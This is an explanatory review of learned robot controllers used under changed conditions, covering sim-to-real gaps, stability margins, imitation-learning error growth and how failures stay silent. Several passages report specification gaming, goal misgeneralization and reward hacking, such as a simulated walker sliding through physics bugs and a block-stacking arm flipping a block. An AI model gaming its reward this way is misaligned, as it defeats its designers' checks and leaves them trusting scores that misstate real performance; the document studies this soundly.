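# Reusing learned controllers under changed conditions, and failures that go unnoticed

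## Learned controllers, changed conditions and silent failure

A learned controller, called a policy in the research literature, is a function that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Engineers train it instead of writing the rules themselves. Such controllers now steer walking robots, racing drones and robot arms. Engineers usually train them in one setting and run them in another, for example moving from a simulator to the real machine, or from one robot arm to a different model. A controller's operating conditions are everything outside it that affects the result: the machine, its sensors, the load, the surroundings and the task settings. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Zero-shot transfer means running the controller under new conditions with no further training.

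A learned controller often still works when it is reused under changed conditions. When it does not, the failure may be obvious, as when a robot falls over. The failure may also be silent, meaning that true performance drops while the signals that operators or testers watch stay in their normal range.

### The feedback loop and the two ways of training

A controller and its machine form a loop. The state of the machine and its surroundings includes positions, speeds, loads and temperatures. Sensors turn part of that state into an observation, which is usually noisy and incomplete. The controller maps the observation, often together with a memory of earlier ones, to a command. The command and the physics then produce the next state. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a fusion-reactor controller that runs this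 loop ten thousand times a second, with 92 sensor values in and 19 coil voltages out. Because each command affects what the sensors pick up next, an early error can affect everything that follows.

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The designers write a reward function, a formula that scores each step by how well it served the task. A training program runs the controller, records the observations, commands and rewards, and adjusts the numbers inside the controller so that well-rewarded commands become more likely. It repeats this many times. The quantity it tries to maximize is the expected return:

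J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the controller, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for command a in state s at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Imitation learning instead uses demonstrations. Someone performs the task, and training fits a function that reproduces the demonstrated command for each observation. This requires no reward function, but it does require knowing which demonstrations succeeded. Bedi (2026) points out in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* that these success labels usually come from the robot's own automatic check. If the check passes a failed attempt, that attempt enters the training set as an example to copy.

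Trial and error on a real machine is slow and breaks things, so most reinforcement learning happens in a simulator. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives the scarcity of real-world data and the consequences of harmful actions as the main reasons. Simulation is also faster, since modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. They also let an experimenter repeat a test exactly, which is impossible with a physical robot.

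### The reality gap and the performance gap

Every simulator leaves something out. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real system it stands for. It has two main parts:

dynamics gap = E[ D( T̂(· | s, a) ‖ T(· | s, a) ) ]

perception gap = E[ D( Ô(· | s) ‖ O(· | s) ) ]

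T gives the probability of each possible next state after command a in state s, and O gives the probability of each possible observation in state s. A hat marks the simulator's version. D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average is over situations that occur on the real system.

The performance gap is the difference between one controller's results in simulation and on the real system:

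G(π) = | Ĵ(π) − J(π) |

Da and colleagues define the gap without the absolute value and allow any measure of performance in place of the return. Their version is more useful for studying silent failure because the sign matters. Suppose one controller completes 90 percent of its tasks in simulation and 60 percent on the machine, and another does the reverse. The absolute gap is 30 points for both, but only the first controller would fail more often than a tester who trusted the simulator would expect.

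One of the two gaps can be large while the other is small. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a perfect copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, since a robust controller can tolerate a good deal of error in its simulator. Conversely, a simulator may be accurate almost everywhere, and training may still produce behaviour that depends on the few places where the simulator is wrong. A small performance gap, which Aljalbout and colleagues write as the objective of transfer, means little without the real-world score, because a controller that fails equally badly in simulation and in reality has a gap of zero.

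### Five places where a shift can enter

"Distribution shift" does not say what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by splitting a single turn of the loop into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the five factors are the state, the observation, the command, the next state and the reward. A separate mechanism produces each factor, and a shift means at least one of these mechanisms has changed. The state counts as a separate source only at the start of a run, because afterwards it follows from the dynamics. The driving and camera examples below come from robot benchmarks that Wibowo and colleagues sort by this scheme, and the battery and collision examples come from Aljalbout and colleagues.

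| Place of the shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The situation in which a run begins | A driving controller from highway training starts on a road with roundabouts and tunnels |
| Dynamics | What follows from the same command in the same state | An ageing battery supplies less voltage, so the motors produce less torque than the command calls for |
| Observation | What the sensors report for the same state | A technician remounts a robot's camera at another angle |
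| Reward | The score for the same step | The simulator scores an arm on exact collision data that the real arm has no means of measuring |
| Policy implementation | How the hardware computes a command from the same controller | An on-board chip stores the controller's numbers in rounded form, and close choices come out differently |

Some effects are hard to classify. Motor firmware often contains undisclosed filters that alter a command after it leaves the controller. Aljalbout and colleagues classify such effects separately, as actuation. Wibowo and colleagues would count them as dynamics, as they do random noise on a robot's commands. Movement in the surroundings counts as a shift in dynamics only if the rule behind it changes. Obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule make every observation different without shifting the dynamics. The rule can change between training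 and use, or while the machine is running.

Unlike the other changes, a change in the reward does not affect the commands of a finished controller, because the controller no longer receives any reward. It does matter if the controller keeps learning while in use, or if it plans its commands by calculating the reward of each option as it runs.

An experimenter knows which mechanism changed, but an engineer in the field often sees only a drop in performance. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to trace the drop to its source. They also construct a case in which the starting images don't reveal any change. A machine starts on the left side of a space with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but the camera image is now mirrored, so the right side looks like the left. The camera shows "left" 70 percent of the time before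 and after. Two of the five mechanisms have changed, but the starting images are statistically identical. The change can be detected only when the machine moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

### Silent failure: which signal stays normal?

A failure is silent only with respect to some signal, so anyone who calls a failure silent has to say which signal didn't show it. Three cases are common, and they need different remedies.

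A bad controller can score well in simulator tests before anyone switches on the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that it may do so simply by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. Anyone who watches the animation can see the problem, but a tester who reads only the scores would take it for success.

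*The readings that operators monitor can stay normal while a controller fails.* These include confidence values, error messages and the robot's own success flag. Bedi tested the success flag in two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. He moved the objects slightly, varied their friction, and kept 500 attempts per task that had passed the robot's check, which used only the arm's own motion data. According to the simulator's record of where the objects ended up, 47.6 percent of these handovers and 31.8 percent of these insertions had failed. The rates depend on the disturbances Bedi chose and on how loose the check was, and the controller was scripted, so they are not estimates for learned controllers in service. Bedi describes the handover failures as ordinary ones that a loose check mislabelled, since the missing weight of the cube showed up clearly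 in the joint data.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes an invented example with a warehouse robot. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. Because its view is obstructed, it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clearance, but its outdated map shows a free aisle. The instruction is harmless, the planned route makes sense, and the low-level motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as correct, so no alarm goes off. Or, who heads a company and published the review under its name, also counts a command as a silent failure if the system accepted it on insufficient evidence, even if no harm follows. This definition is reasonable for a safety check, but it covers more than losses of true performance.

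Robots can also fail by making no progress on their task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats inconsistent moment-to-moment behaviour and deviations in task progress as separate things to monitor, even when conditions appear normal. A monitor that detects only jerky movement would miss an arm that moves smoothly but never finishes the job.

*The training curve can show reward rising while performance on the real aim gets worse.* In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect substitute for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true one. They call a substitute unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is strict, and a designer who can see only the substitute cannot tell from the curve whether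 it holds.

This last case mostly occurs during training, because engineers normally stop computing the reward once the controller is in use. Tracey and colleagues say this explicitly about their fusion controllers. Engineers often couldn't compute the reward anyway, because it can depend on quantities that a simulator supplies but no sensor on the real machine measures. Without the number that defined success in training, operators have to rely on stand-ins such as flags, sensor limits and error counts.

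### Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and loss of skill

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego-stacking task in which the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without placing it on the blue block. The fault was in the specification, which Krakovna and colleagues take to include the simulator as well as the reward. The sliding walker is therefore also an example of specification gaming.

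Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct. The controller keeps its skill under new conditions but uses it to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a game-playing program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program generally ran past it, avoiding the obstacles competently, and stopped at the right-hand end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals.

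Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test, under which goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward under the new conditions is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), where τ is the recorded behaviour. The inequality means that the behaviour is more probable under a policy guided by some reward function than under one that was not optimized for anything. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, with at most some quick tuning. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, without implying an inner wish or plan.

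Plain loss of skill is a different failure again, and Shah and colleagues show the contrast within a single simulated world. Their program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert partner showed the way. When the experimenters flipped the program's view upside down, it lost its skill, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed it neatly around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. This second result was worse, since standing still would usually have scored 0 or 1. It is also harder to notice, because an observer watching for stalls and erratic movement would catch only the upside-down case. The penalties were at least visible in the experiment, but a working machine would normally have no reward to read.

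The distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a controller that plans with an internal model of its surroundings. Improving that model should reduce loss of skill, but if the controller's built-in measure of success is biased, it may only help the controller plan more competently towards the wrong result. In practice, the two problems are often hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that nobody can yet show conclusively that a given system learned a goal that only correlated with the intended one in training, and that outside the laboratory a wrong goal may often lead to a loss of capability anyway. These labels are therefore most reliable where the experimenters controlled both the training and the change in conditions.

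### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on transfer and silent failure is uneven. Theory can limit how much performance may fall when conditions change, but under assumptions that a real machine may not meet. Trials of the same controller in simulation and on the machine measure the performance gap directly, though only for the machines and tasks available to the laboratory. Experiments that alter one condition at a time are better at establishing causes, but most are done in simulators. Accident investigations, such as the US road-safety regulator's work on Tesla's driving software, concern systems in everyday use, but they begin with failures that somebody noticed and so cannot show how many went unnoticed. Trials of detectors and preventive methods measure how much these help against failures that the experimenters could produce and label.

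## How much performance a change of conditions can cost, in theory

If engineers knew exactly how far a simulator departs from the real machine, they could use the simulation lemma to calculate the most performance a controller might lose in moving from one to the other. Kearns and Singh proved the first version of the lemma in 2002 for a different purpose. Their learning program built a model of an unknown system as it explored, and they needed a rule for when the model was good enough to plan with.

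### The simulation lemma, step by step

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the form in use today with all its constants. It compares the same controller on two systems, here the real machine and its simulator. P(s′ | s) is the probability that the real machine moves from state s to state s′ when the controller picks the command, and R(s) is the expected reward in state s. A hat again marks the simulator's version. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe the simulator's error:

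ε_P = the largest value, over all states s, of Σ | P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s) |

ε_R = the largest value, over all states s, of | R(s) − R̂(s) |

If the simulator assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states, ε_P is 0.01, because the sum counts that half percent once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

The derivation starts from the value V(s), the expected return from state s onwards. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the machine goes next:

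V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

The simulator has the same equation with hats. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting the term γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′), splits the difference into three parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The reward part is at most ε_R. In the middle part, V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the return from earning the full reward at every step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from V changes nothing. With the midpoint 1/(2(1−γ)) as that constant, no value is further than 1/(2(1−γ)) from zero, and the middle part is at most γε_P/(2(1−γ)). The last part is a weighted average of the same difference one step later. If Δ is the largest difference over all states, this part is at most γΔ. Together:

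Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_P / (2(1−γ)) + γΔ

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R / (1−γ) + γε_P / (2(1−γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. The performance loss from an error in the reward grows in proportion to this horizon, but the loss from an error in the dynamics grows with its square, because the simulator can be wrong at every step and a single wrong step can lose all of the remaining return.

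For a discount of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is two seconds for a controller that issues 50 commands a second. The largest possible return is also 100. The factor in front of ε_P is 0.99/0.0002, or 4,950. A simulator that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step could therefore misestimate the return by up to 49.5, about half the maximum. At just over one percent, the bound passes 100 and is useless, since no controller can lose more than the maximum return. With a discount of 0.999, the bound exceeds the maximum return at about a tenth of a percent.

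Lobel and Parr showed that part of this pessimism comes from the proof. The recursion counts a fresh error of ε_P at every step, even for probability that has already drifted to the wrong place, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They instead tracked the overlap between the real and the simulated distributions. After t steps the two still share at least (1 − ε_P/2)ᵗ of their probability, and this leads to a smaller bound:

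Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

The figures below are for a discount of 0.99 and an exact reward.

| Probability misplaced per step | ε_P | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

Nobody can improve on the right-hand column without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of systems that reaches it exactly. In one system the controller stays in a rewarding state forever, and in the other it slips at each step, with probability ε_P/2, into a state with no reward and no way out. A walking robot comes close to this case if it never falls in simulation but has a half-percent chance per step of falling and staying down on the real floor. Its return on the real floor is a third lower than in simulation.

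The results so far apply to a fixed controller. Lobel and Parr show that if training picks the controller that does best in the simulator, its shortfall against the best possible controller on the real machine can be twice as large as the error for a fixed controller. The simulator may undervalue the controller that is really best and overvalue the selected one, and the two errors add up.

### Average accuracy and exploitable errors

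The lemma uses the simulator's worst error over all states, whereas the dynamics gap defined by Aljalbout and colleagues is an average over situations on the real machine, which is much easier to estimate. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the data from which engineers built the model. This version keeps the square of the effective horizon and adds a second term, which grows as the new controller behaves more differently from the one that collected the data. It is therefore informative for a controller that stays close to the earlier one's behaviour, and much less so for one that training has pushed towards higher scores.

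Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, take this difficulty as their starting point. They would judge a simulator by its performance gap for the controller that exposes it most:

minimize over simulators: the maximum over π of | J(π) − Ĵ(π) |

This is a game in which one player repairs the simulator and the other looks for a controller whose performance the simulator predicts badly. Dann and colleagues prove that this search through all possible controllers is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward is the simulator's one-step error, as scored by a separate function called a critic. The same trial and error that would exploit the simulator's errors can therefore find them first, and engineers can collect new data from the real system where the simulator is weak. In experiments on a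 controlled two-dimensional scenario, much simpler than a robot hand or a car, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and controllers trained purely in simulation came close to the best achievable performance.

Dann and colleagues also show that a simulator can match the real system's best achievable return and still be useless for training, because two systems with the same best return may have no good controllers in common.

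### When the controller's own mistakes change the conditions

In imitation learning the machine can stay exactly as it was and the conditions still change. Training uses the states that the expert visited. Once the learned controller makes a mistake, it may reach a state the expert never showed it, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this compounding of errors. In what follows, T is the number of steps in the task, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J stands for the total cost, so lower is better. If the controller π departs from the expert's command with probability ε, averaged over the expert's own states, then

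J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 100, which means failure at every step. A controller that is right 99 percent of the time can do this badly because the one percent error rate is an average over the task. If all the mistakes fall on the first step, the controller goes wrong there every time and never reaches the other 99 states that the expert visited, where it would have acted correctly.

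Less contrived cases fall in between. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each previous output as its next input. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For the same ε and T, this is about 29. After one error, the program stays on the wrong track until a second error happens to return it to the right one.

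The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to train on the states that the learner itself reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the current controller, asks the expert which command would have been right in each state along the way, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The bound then becomes

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the extra cost falls from 100 to 1.

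That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. In the second bound, ε is the error rate in the learner's own states, which include awkward ones that smooth demonstrations never reach, so it may well be higher than one percent. The factor u also depends on the machine. An expert driver can correct a slight drift across the lane within a few steps, so u is small. If the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, u is of order T, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is then no better than before. The method also requires running a half-trained controller, which on a physical machine may be the risk the engineers wanted to avoid.

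These results assume that the learner can match the expert's command exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for a choice among a few buttons, but a learner will almost never exactly reproduce a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the machine is stable, so that disturbances die out by themselves, and the expert is smooth and predictable.

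The proof uses two machines, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the machines apart. A learner that imitates the expert therefore destabilizes one of them, and its small errors then compound. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would be a poor imitation of the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands or random ones led to smaller final errors than any of the controllers trained on demonstrations did.

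The theorem covers controllers that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most some fixed noise added. Simchowitz and colleagues found that controllers outside this class did better, especially those that commit to a short sequence of commands at a time (action chunking). Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path also remove the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning (2025)* builds on these two exceptions because changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent the exponential growth. The result is stricter for machines that are unstable on their own, where no learning method avoids the exponential growth in every case without a wider spread of demonstrations or further interaction.

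### Stability margins

Control engineers usually start from a different question: how far can the machine change before the feedback loop stops being stable? A small example shows why this matters. Take a machine whose deviation x from the desired position grows by itself, and an actuator of strength b:

dx/dt = x + bu

The controller applies u = −1.5x, so dx/dt = (1 − 1.5b)x. The deviation x shrinks if b is larger than 2/3 and grows if b is smaller. The last column gives the squared deviation integrated over all time after a push of size 1, which is 1/(2(1.5b − 1)) when the loop is stable. Time is in seconds.

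| Actuator strength b | Rate of change, 1 − 1.5b | A deviation | Total squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.5 | halves every 1.4 s | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | halves every 3.5 s | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.05 | halves every 13.9 s | 10 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | doubles every 6.9 s | no finite value |

A machine whose actuator loses 30 percent of its strength (b = 0.7) still works, though slowly, but it fails when the loss reaches 40 percent (b = 0.6). The result at b = 0.8 gives little warning of this failure, since a straight line through the first two rows would predict a total of 4 at b = 0.6. A check of the resting position alone would find nothing wrong at b = 0.7, because feedback still brings x back to zero.

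A more careful design would have tolerated a weaker actuator. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands for a linear machine whose full state it can measure. For this machine with b = 1, the LQR gain is 1 + √(1 + q), where q is the weight on deviations relative to commands. This gain is at least 2, so the loop stays stable at any actuator strength above one half. LQR controllers for larger machines with one actuator have the same tolerance.

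Most real controllers cannot measure the full state. The standard extension, called LQG, adds a filter that estimates the state from noisy sensor readings. The resulting controller is optimal for the model and noise that the designer assumed. However, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that LQG has no guaranteed safety margin, although many engineers had hoped it would keep the original one.

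Doyle's machine has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator, and is unstable without control. The optimal design has two gains: f for the controller, which rises with the weight on accuracy, and d for the filter, which rises with the disturbances that the designer expects. If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(fd)

With both gains at 10, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1 percent too strong or 8 percent too weak. Higher gains shrink this tolerance toward zero. Learned controllers differ from LQG in many ways, but they too are optimized for average performance under a model, usually from incomplete sensor readings. That objective does not reward a stability margin unless training also varies the model, as domain randomization does.

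Comparing actuator strengths works when only the actuator has changed. For other changes, control theorists use the gap metric, which Simchowitz and colleagues credit to Zames and El-Sakkary. It measures the distance between two linear machines, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how closely the records of commands and responses that one can produce match those of the other. Two machines can behave very differently when left alone and still be close on this scale. A deviation slowly grows under dx/dt = 0.01x + u and slowly dies out under dx/dt = −0.01x + u, but the distance between the two machines is only about 0.02 because almost any sensible feedback handles both.

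A controller that stabilizes one machine has a margin measured on the same scale, and it stabilizes every machine whose distance from the first is smaller than that margin. The example above agrees with this when distance is measured with a later variant of the metric by Glenn Vinnicombe. The controller u = −1.5x on the machine with b = 1 has a margin of 1/√26, or 0.196. The distance to the machine with b = 0.7 is 0.174, which is inside the margin, and the distance to the machine with b = 0.6 is 0.243, which is outside it. At b = 2/3, where the loop stops being stable, the distance equals the margin.

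A controller can still work when the distance exceeds the margin. Doubling the actuator's strength to b = 2 puts the machine at a distance of 0.33, well outside the margin, but the deviation then dies out four times as fast as before. The theorem guarantees safety inside the margin but does not determine whether any particular machine beyond it is safe. It also assumes linear machines and controllers, so for a neural network it applies at best to small movements around an operating point.

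### The model error that nobody knows beforehand

Each of these guarantees depends on a quantity that engineers do not know before deployment: ε_P for the simulation lemma, the error rate in the learner's own states for imitation, and the distance to the real machine for the gap metric. They can estimate these quantities only with data from the real system, and a guarantee requires a great deal of it. In the analysis by Kearns and Singh, the number of visits to each state that suffices for an accurate model grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the tolerated loss multiplies the visits by 16. The number of visits also grows with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. Estimates also do not account for wear that occurs after the tests, for example in a gearbox.

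Even when the error is known, the bound it gives can be uninformative. Suppose a simulator without randomness puts a gripper one millimetre away from where the real gripper goes. The real and simulated next states then have no overlap, so ε_P takes its largest value of 2, and Lobel and Parr's bound at a discount of 0.99 is 99 out of a possible 100. In practice the millimetre may not matter. For this reason, Dann and colleagues recommend measures that account for distance, so that a near miss counts as a small error. They also describe the opposite extreme, a room where a television shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the camera image badly, but it can be perfect for training because the static does not affect the return.

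A large bound means only that the theory cannot rule out failure. Many transfers succeed even where the simulation lemma would permit a complete loss of performance, because real machines rarely resemble the worst case in which the bound is exact, and because feedback corrects many errors that the lemma allows to accumulate.

Engineers can get around the unknown error by letting the controller keep learning on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) analyses why this can make a working controller worse. Training relies on a critic, a network that estimates the return of each command. On the real machine, the critic's estimates are out of date and some are too high. Training steers the controller towards the overrated commands. These lead to states where the critic has even less data, so the next round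 of updates starts from worse estimates.

In this approximation, each critic update multiplies the remaining error by a factor q below 1, so M critic updates before each change to the controller leave at most qᴹ of the error. If q were 0.9, one update would leave 90 percent of the error and twenty would leave 12 percent. The approximation holds only while the critic is already close to correct, and how close it is after the move from simulator to machine again depends on the unknown difference between the two.

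## Why a failure can go unnoticed, in theory

A controller can lose performance in any of these ways without its operators noticing. This can happen for four reasons, each of which calls for a different kind of check.

### Feedback hides faults

Feedback keeps the output on target when something changes, so a controller that does this well also removes the most obvious sign of the change.

Take a machine that, unlike the one in the stability example, settles by itself. Under a constant command u, its output comes to rest at y = bu, where b is again the strength of the actuator. The target is 1, and the actuator cannot carry out a command above 1.5. The controller uses integral control, which means that it keeps adjusting the command in proportion to the remaining error:

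du/dt = k(1 − y)

The command stops changing only when the error is zero or the command reaches its limit. The machine therefore comes to rest exactly on target, with u = 1/b, if 1/b is at most 1.5.

| Actuator strength b | Command at rest | Output at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 (limit) | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 (limit) | 0.75 |

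An operator who watches only the output cannot tell a healthy actuator from one that has lost 30 percent of its strength. At b = 0.7 the task is still going well, so this is not yet a silent failure, but the machine has almost no reserve left. If a new load takes 0.1 off the output, the healthy machine raises its command to 1.1 and stays on target. The weakened one would need a command of 1.57, which is above the limit, so its output drops to 0.95.

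A sudden fault causes a brief error in the output. If k is 1 per second and the machine responds quickly, an abrupt 30 percent loss drops the output to 0.7, and the output takes a little over three seconds to recover to 0.97. Slow wear causes almost no error. If b falls by 0.1 per hour, the error stays below 0.0001 until the command reaches its limit.

Learned controllers may not contain an integrator, although one with a memory can learn to behave as if it did. Strong feedback without memory has much the same effect. With the rule u = 20(1 − y), the output settles at 0.952 when the actuator's strength b is 1, and at 0.933 when b is 0.7. A 30 percent loss of strength therefore lowers the output by only 2 percent, while the command rises by 40 percent. Some adaptive controllers, including the one on the X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967, also raise their gain when the controls become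 less effective.

The simplest response is to monitor effort as well as error, which is easy because the controller already has the command. However, a high command can have more than one cause. A healthy actuator with a load that takes 0.43 off the output also settles at a command of 1.43 and an output of 1. While both machines are at rest, their records are identical.

A small test signal separates the two cases. If engineers add 0.05 to the command and measure the output before the feedback cancels the change, the output rises by 0.05 on the healthy machine and by 0.035 on the weakened one. Control engineers call this active fault diagnosis. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes it from passive diagnosis, which adds no signal. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) gives a feedback-controlled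 example in which reliable diagnosis was impossible without an extra input. With a small extra input, the algorithm identified the correct model of the system after 400 time steps, while the outputs stayed close to their targets.

*Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) aims to shorten this delay. For each condition the machine might be in, the method computes a set of values that must include zero while that condition lasts. It then chooses both the test signal and the settings of the program that estimates the machine's state so that zero leaves the set as fast as possible once the condition has changed. Methods of this kind compare models that engineers wrote in advance, so they may mistake an unlisted fault for a listed one. They also disturb the machine slightly.

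### Training data that fit several goals

A controller can also have the wrong goal from the start, on a machine that works perfectly. Suppose two reward functions, R and R′, give the same reward for everything that can happen under the training conditions. Then for every controller π,

J(π, R) = J(π, R′)

Testing a controller on new cases drawn from the training conditions, however many, can show whether it has merely memorized its training, but not which of the two goals it learned. The coin-collecting program that learned to run to the right would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, when several reward functions often explain the same behaviour.

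They name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. Training must be varied enough to produce a robust skill, because otherwise the program tends to memorize sequences of commands that fail under new conditions. There must also be another goal that goes along with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Almost every practical problem meets both conditions, but they do not guarantee that training produces the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn, for example because it relies on simpler features or because progress towards it brings more frequent rewards.

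In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. In training, the program could have earned the reward by following either colour or shape.

The two goals can be hard to tell apart even if they don't match perfectly. Suppose they call for different behaviour in one training situation out of a thousand. A controller with the wrong goal can still succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and a test of a thousand situations has a 37 percent chance of including none where the goals differ. If one does appear, a tester would probably attribute the single failure to imperfect skill.

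Engineers can respond by building situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, and a single situation may rule out several wrong goals. Suppose an arm has always had to drop parts into a red bin, which was also the left-hand bin and the nearest. If engineers move the red bin to the far right and the arm still chooses it, then neither position nor distance alone was guiding the arm. Such situations also help in training, and Langosco and colleagues found that even a small share of them made a large difference. But somebody has to think of a feature before building a situation that tests it. Colour and position come to mind easily, but a shadow that always fell on the red bin in the training hall may not.

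### Proxy rewards that rise while the true reward falls

In the third case the controller does pursue the reward its designers wrote down, but that reward is only a proxy for what they want. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ hackable, relative to a set of controllers, if the set contains two controllers π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from policy π to policy π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

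| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone scores higher than bedroom plus kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic plus bedroom scores higher than the kitchen alone |

The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. They may not be safe if it can also clean a room with some probability. With the proxy in the first row, for example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time has a proxy score of 0.4 and a true score of 1.4. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 50 percent of the time, the proxy score rises to 0.5 and the true score falls to 0.5.

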